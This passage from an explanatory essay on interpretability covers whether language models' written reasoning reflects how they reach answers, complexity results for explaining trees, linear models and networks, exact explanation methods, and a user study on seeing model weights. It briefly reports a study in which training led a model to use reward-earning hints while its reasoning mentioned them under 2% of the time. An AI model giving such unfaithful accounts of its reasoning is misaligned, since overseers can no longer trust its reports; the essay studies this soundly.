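The lens finds only concepts that a single token can name, and replacing a concept does not always work. In a test with countries, months, animals and numbers, replacements changed the answer as predicted in only 76 of 192 trials, and they worked poorly for numbers. The line-length result may therefore partly reflect how badly the lens detects numbers, although this can't explain why numbers appeared when the researchers asked for them.

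### When the answer depends on the written steps

Hints may be an unfairly hard test of written reasoning, because a model can use a hint without writing anything down. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of steps in a row before it outputs a token. For a longer calculation, it has to write intermediate results into the text and use them as input. The text should then contain at least some of what produced the answer.

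Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a language model's written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. Young reports that the effect varied greatly between tasks, so some answers depended on the written steps. Baker and colleagues argue that written reasoning can help people notice a model's misbehaviour even if it doesn't exactly match the internal computation.

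But it is hard to know in advance which tasks require a model to write out its steps. Claude Opus 4.5 answered (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 correctly without writing any. Using Gurnee and colleagues' lens, the intermediate results 21 and 42 and the answer 49 could be seen becoming prominent in successively later layers. If the model had also written out these steps, a reader could not have told whether the answer depended on the written version. To find out, a researcher would have to alter the written steps and check whether the answer changed, as Lanham and colleagues did.

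The written steps may also be necessary but incomplete. A model might need a long calculation to defend an option it picked because of the professor. In another of Chen and colleagues' experiments, training made the model use hints that earned a reward more often, but its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time. When a hint gives away the answer, the model doesn't need to work anything out in writing.

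For some tasks, developers can make sure the answer depends on the written steps. Lyu and colleagues have a model translate a question into a program, for example in Python, and a computer then runs the program. The program is a faithful account of the calculation because running it produces the answer. It does not explain why the model wrote that program instead of another. Many questions also have no useful translation into code.

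## The same questions put to every model

Computer scientists have asked the same questions about decision trees, linear models and neural networks, and have worked out how hard it is to compute exact answers for each.

### How hard a question can be

A question about a model is easy, in the formal sense, if some method always answers it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For a model with 100 yes-or-no features, 100³ steps is a million, while trying every combination of feature values takes about 10³⁰ steps.

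Harder questions fall into several classes:

- **NP:** one example can quickly prove that the answer is yes. To prove that changing three features can flip an output, someone only has to run the model on the changed input. Finding that input may take very long.
- **coNP:** one example can quickly prove that the answer is no. A set of features does not fix the output if a single input has the same values for them and gets a different output.
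- **Σ₂ᵖ** ("sigma-two-p"): even checking a proposed example may be hard. Someone who claims that some three features fix the output can name them, but checking them is itself a coNP question.
- **#P:** the task is to count, for example how many possible applicants a bank's model would approve.

A question is "complete" for a class if it belongs to that class and is at least as hard as every other question in it. A polynomial-time method for one NP-complete question would give one for every question in NP, but most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method exists for NP-complete questions. They also believe that Σ₂ᵖ is harder than NP, and that #P is harder still.

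### Three kinds of model

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three kinds of model that take yes-or-no features and have two possible outputs. The first is tree-like diagrams, which include decision trees and diagrams whose branches can rejoin, as long as no path tests a feature twice. The second is linear threshold models, which add up a constant and the weights of the features present, and give a positive output if the total is at least zero. The third is multilayer networks whose nodes have rectifiers, like the node in the face recognition example.

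| Question | Tree-like diagram | Linear threshold model | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most *k* features flip the output? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do any *k* features, or fewer, fix the output? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does this particular set of features fix the output? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| How many completions of a partial input get a positive output? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

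(A completion fills in the features that a partial input leaves open.)

Networks are the hardest kind of model on the first three questions and tie for hardest on the fourth, because their nodes can do logic. If *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, a node that computes *x* + *y* − 1 and replaces negative results with 0 outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". A node that computes 1 − *x* gives "not". These two operations are enough to build any logical formula, so any logic puzzle can be turned into a network. A fast method for explaining every network would therefore solve every such puzzle.

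Deeper networks seem even harder to explain. Barceló and colleagues show that the smallest-change question is harder to answer for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, if the weights have few digits and an unproven assumption about complexity classes is true.

### Naive Bayes as a linear threshold model

Naive Bayes with two classes and yes-or-no features belongs in the middle column. Suppose a feature contributes *a* to the log-odds when it is present and *b* when it is absent. If *x* is 1 for present and 0 for absent, its contribution is

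*b* + (*a* − *b*)*x*.

The *b* is there whatever the value of *x*, so we can add it to the constant, and *a* − *b* becomes the feature's weight. The three-word spam filter had a prior of −0.41. The contributions for absent words are −0.31 for "free", +0.09 for "meeting" and −0.10 for "winner", which bring the constant to −0.72. The filter therefore blocks a message if

−0.72 + 2.10 × free − 1.69 × meeting + 2.40 × winner > 0.

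With all three words present, the total is the same 2.08 as before, apart from rounding.

Some features, such as a passenger's class on the *Titanic*, have more than two values, so one weight is not enough. Marques-Silva and colleagues instead give each value its own weight. Their sorting method for finding the smallest sufficient reason also works for models with these features, and for numerical features with known upper and lower limits.

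### Why neither trees nor linear models always win

A program can always find the smallest sufficient reason quickly for a linear model, but it may not be able to for a tree. Sorting the features works for a linear model because fixing a feature guarantees the same amount whichever others are fixed. In a tree, fixing one feature may achieve nothing until the program also fixes a second, and ranking the features individually would not reveal that.

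Counting the possible applicants a model would approve is, by contrast, easy with a decision tree. Ana's tree approved applicants with a clean record who also had either a high income or a guarantor. One path to "approve" tests only income and the payment record, so it covers two of the eight possible applicants, one with a guarantor and one without. The other path tests all three features and covers one. No applicant can follow two paths, so a program can add these numbers to get three out of eight. If the bank knows only that someone has a low income, one of the four possible combinations of the other two features leads to approval.

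The spam filter blocks three of the four possible messages that contain "free". We find this by checking each message, because the filter has no paths to add up. With a vocabulary of 60 words, there would be 2⁵⁹ such messages to check. The general problem resembles counting the ways to fill a bag without exceeding a weight limit, which is #P-complete.

There are two ways around this problem. If the weights are small whole numbers, a program can keep a table of how many combinations of words produce each total. For 60 words with weights between −50 and 50, there are at most about 3,000 possible totals, so the table needs at most about 180,000 entries. A developer could round a filter's weights to small whole numbers, but the count would then be exact only for the rounded filter. Barceló and colleagues also show that a program can quickly estimate the count for any linear model to within a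 chosen percentage. Under standard assumptions, no such method exists for multilayer networks.

The decision diagrams that Shih and colleagues built from Naive Bayes models also make counting easy, but only because the difficult computation is done earlier, when the diagram is built.

Trees also get some of their advantage from their size. Polynomial time is measured relative to the size of the model, and a tree can be far larger than a linear model that does the same job. For example, a linear model that outputs the majority choice of 41 voters needs only 41 equal weights and a constant. In a tree for the same task, every path must test at least 21 votes, so each leaf covers at most one in 2²¹ of the possible vote combinations, and the tree needs more than two million leaves.

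### Short reasons and shortest reasons

The second row of the table concerns the smallest sufficient reason, meaning the smallest set of features that fixes an output. It is often much easier to find a sufficient reason from which no feature can be removed, though a smaller one may exist.

Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, use a classifier that recognises hollyhocks by four features. One version is a rule list, in which the first rule that applies settles the output:

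1. If the plant loses its leaves in winter and the leaves are heart-shaped, it is a hollyhock.
2. If it keeps its leaves, it is not.
3. If it has large flowers and a light green stem, it is a hollyhock.
4. Otherwise, it is not.

A plant with all four features (winter leaf loss, heart-shaped leaves, large flowers and a light green stem) has two sufficient reasons. One is that it loses its leaves and they are heart-shaped. The other is that it loses its leaves, has large flowers and has a light green stem. Neither can be shortened, but the first is smaller. A program that drops features one at a time finds the longer reason if it drops the leaf shape first, and the shorter one if it drops the flowers first.

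As with the paths of a tree, this method needs only one check per feature. Marques-Silva explains that the same is true of any classifier, because fixing more features can never undo a guarantee. Models differ in how long each check takes.

Audemard and colleagues examine nine tasks, including finding one sufficient reason, listing counterfactuals, counting the inputs in a class and checking whether a feature is irrelevant. Another task is to check that an output never changes in the wrong direction, for example that earning more would never turn a bank's approval into a refusal. All nine tasks are tractable for decision trees but NP-hard for rule lists, sets of "if any of these conditions holds" rules, random forests, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network.

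The result for rules is surprising because people generally consider rule lists as readable as trees. The difficulty comes from the "otherwise" between rules, since a late rule applies only if all the earlier ones fail, and they may fail in many combinations. This hardly matters with four rules but might with hundreds.

One of the nine tasks, finding "minimum-cardinality explanations", is different from the task that Barceló and colleagues found NP-complete for trees, although the two sound alike. A minimum-cardinality explanation is the smallest set of present features that gives the same decision when all the others are absent, whereas a sufficient reason must guarantee the decision whatever the others are. Suppose a bank approves people with a high income who have either both a mortgage and home insurance or neither. For a customer with all three, the minimum-cardinality explanation is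 her high income alone. But her high income isn't a sufficient reason, because the bank would refuse her if she had the mortgage without the insurance.

### Exact explanations of neural networks

A program can also drop features one at a time from a neural network's input, but checking whether the remaining features still guarantee the output is then coNP-complete. For each check, the program calls a verifier, which searches for an input that has the same values for those features but gets a different output.

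With earlier exact methods, the number of these searches grows in proportion to the number of inputs (*Explaining, Fast and Slow*, 2025). A cropped face photograph has 12,544 pixels, so explaining it would take almost nine days at one minute per search. Each search would probably take longer than that for a network with 62 million weights.

The method proposed in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* saves time by working on a simplified network first:

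1. Build a smaller network, designed so that any set of features that fixes its output also fixes the output of the original.
2. Find such a set for the smaller network. It may include features that the original network does not need.
3. Put back some of the detail and shorten the set.
4. Repeat until the set provably cannot be shortened for the original network either.

A user who stops early still has a set that fixes the output, though it may be longer than necessary.

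*FAME: Formal Abstract Minimal Explanation for Neural Networks* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that calculates limits the output cannot cross while many features vary together. If the output stays on the same side of the decision, the program drops those features from the explanation. The method is unrelated to Zhang and Günther's face maps, which are also called FAME.

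Such limits can be too wide. Suppose two nodes both copy an input that lies between 0 and 1, and the output is the first node minus the second plus 0.1. The output is always 0.1. A program that treats each node separately would calculate limits of −0.9 and 1.1, and would keep a feature that has no effect. Boumazouza and colleagues use tighter limits, but these can still be too wide, so they estimate how many unnecessary features may remain, partly by searching for changes that actually flip the output.

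They report shorter explanations and faster running times than VeriX+, an earlier exact method, on "medium- to large-scale neural networks". They describe their method as the first to scale to large networks while making explanations smaller. "Large" here probably means large compared with the networks earlier exact methods could handle. The method may not extend to a working face matcher, let alone a language model.

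The guarantee also depends on how far the program lets the free pixels change. If each can change only slightly, the result shows only that slight changes can't flip the output, which is weaker than what a sufficient reason guarantees.

### What the complexity results leave out

Hardness results describe the worst case. A class of models is hard to explain if some of its members are, so the table does not show that any particular network is hard to explain. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a finer analysis to look for the properties that make a model hard to explain in practice.

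Marques-Silva thinks that people in AI often overstate the importance of such results. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for planning problems such as allocating a factory's materials, can take exponential time in theory but rarely does in practice. Logic solvers have also improved so much over two decades that they can now solve many NP-hard problems. But he also says that the best-known limitation of exact explanation methods is the difficulty of scaling them to complex models, so better solvers have not removed the problem for networks.

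The polynomial-time results are more informative than the hardness results. They guarantee that the method for shortening a decision tree's paths runs in polynomial time on every tree, whereas an NP-hard result means only that nobody can give such a guarantee. In the Naive Bayes experiments, most of the decision diagrams took too much computation to build, as expected from the theory, but sorting the features found the same kind of reason almost instantly.

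Computing time is also a poor guide to whether a person can understand a model. A program can quickly count the approvals in a decision tree with a million leaves, but nobody could read that tree. Anyone can follow the hollyhock rules, although the questions are hard to compute for rule lists in general. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability. The calculations can still help a reader, because even a decision made by the million-leaf tree might have a sufficient reason with only three features.

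### Whether seeing the workings helps people

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people use a simple model better when they can see how it works. In the first of four experiments, 1,250 people recruited online estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model.

Some participants had a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. About half of the participants with each model also saw its weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. The rest saw only the apartment's features and the predicted price. A fifth group had no model. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for all but one of the apartments, so differences between the groups that had a model came almost entirely from how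 the experimenters presented it.

After ten practice apartments, each person went through twelve more. They guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model overpriced them because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were clearly the best at guessing its predictions. Being able to predict a model's output this way is simulatability, the first of Lipton's three properties, and the simple, open model had an advantage here.

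However, they did not follow the predictions more closely than people who had the eight-feature model without its weights. They reported only slightly more confidence in the predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On ordinary apartments, people would on average have done better to accept the model's price than to adjust it.

Seeing the weights also made people worse at catching a serious error. When the model overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the weights stayed closer to its price than people who did not. If the weights had made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance only about three times in a thousand.

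Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the test with changes, using new participants each time:

| Experiment | People | Main change | Did people follow the simple, open model more closely on ordinary apartments? | Effect of the weights on correcting the three-bathroom error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | No | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | Prices closer to the US average | No | Harmful |
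| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated each price before seeing any model | No | No significant effect |
| 4 | 800 | Half were warned about unusual apartments | Not compared | Harmful without the warning, not significant with it |

The third experiment also measured how far people moved their estimates towards the model's price. Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway. People moved about as far with the simple, open model as with the eight-feature one whose weights they couldn't see.

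The weights probably distracted people from the apartment. A message pointing out the odd mix of bedrooms and bathrooms helped people correct the price, and the harm from seeing the weights largely disappeared. For the most extreme apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, people who saw the weights still did worse, though the difference could easily have been chance.

The participants were members of the public using one kind of model for one task, and the results might differ for a doctor reading a decision tree. The results also don't contradict the gains people made with EluciDebug, because its users could change the weights as well as see them. But they are a good reason not to assume that someone who understands a model will notice when it is wrong.

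The weights did help the experimenters, who designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing how much the model would overvalue bathrooms. People who have time to study a model before anyone uses it may therefore benefit more from its openness than people who have to judge one case after another.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking them for their own estimate first, and hiding the weights until users request them. But having to press even one key may put people off looking at an explanation.

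### Six systems compared

One round of Watson's ranking is a linear model, so sorting would find an exact sufficient reason among its scores if those scores could vary independently. But some scores depend on the other candidates, and Watson's final answer depends on several rounds, so such a reason would not explain how Watson got from the clue to the answer.

Even a perfect method might find no useful sufficient reason for a language model's answer, because a true one might have to include almost the whole text. Suppose we fix the words "capital of Uganda" in a question and let the rest of the text be anything. The rest could include an instruction to name the capital of Kenya instead, so the fixed words do not guarantee the answer "Kampala".

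| System | What it can report | Is the report faithful? | Do the parts have names? | Are exact sufficient reasons feasible? | How it typically misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule system | The rules that fired and the facts they used | Yes, if a program reads them from the record of the run | Yes | Often for small rule sets, but no known method is fast for all | A rule looks like a full justification but omits why experts believe it |
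| Decision tree | The tests on one path | Yes | Yes | Yes, though finding the smallest can be slow | An unnecessary test looks like a condition for the output |
| Naive Bayes | The prior and each feature's contribution | Yes | Yes | Yes, including the smallest | Two features that carry the same information look like separate evidence |
| IBM Watson | Groups of evidence scores and the passages behind them | Largely, for one round of ranking | Yes, for the groups | For one round at most | A bar or passage looks decisive but shows only part of how Watson combined the scores |
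| Face recognition network | A similarity score, node equations and saliency maps | The score and equations are; the maps only partly | No | Not at the size of working systems | A bright region looks like a matching facial feature |
| Language model | Written reasons and citations | Sometimes, but the text alone cannot show when | The words do; most internal nodes do not | No | A correct, fluent reason may have had no effect on the answer |
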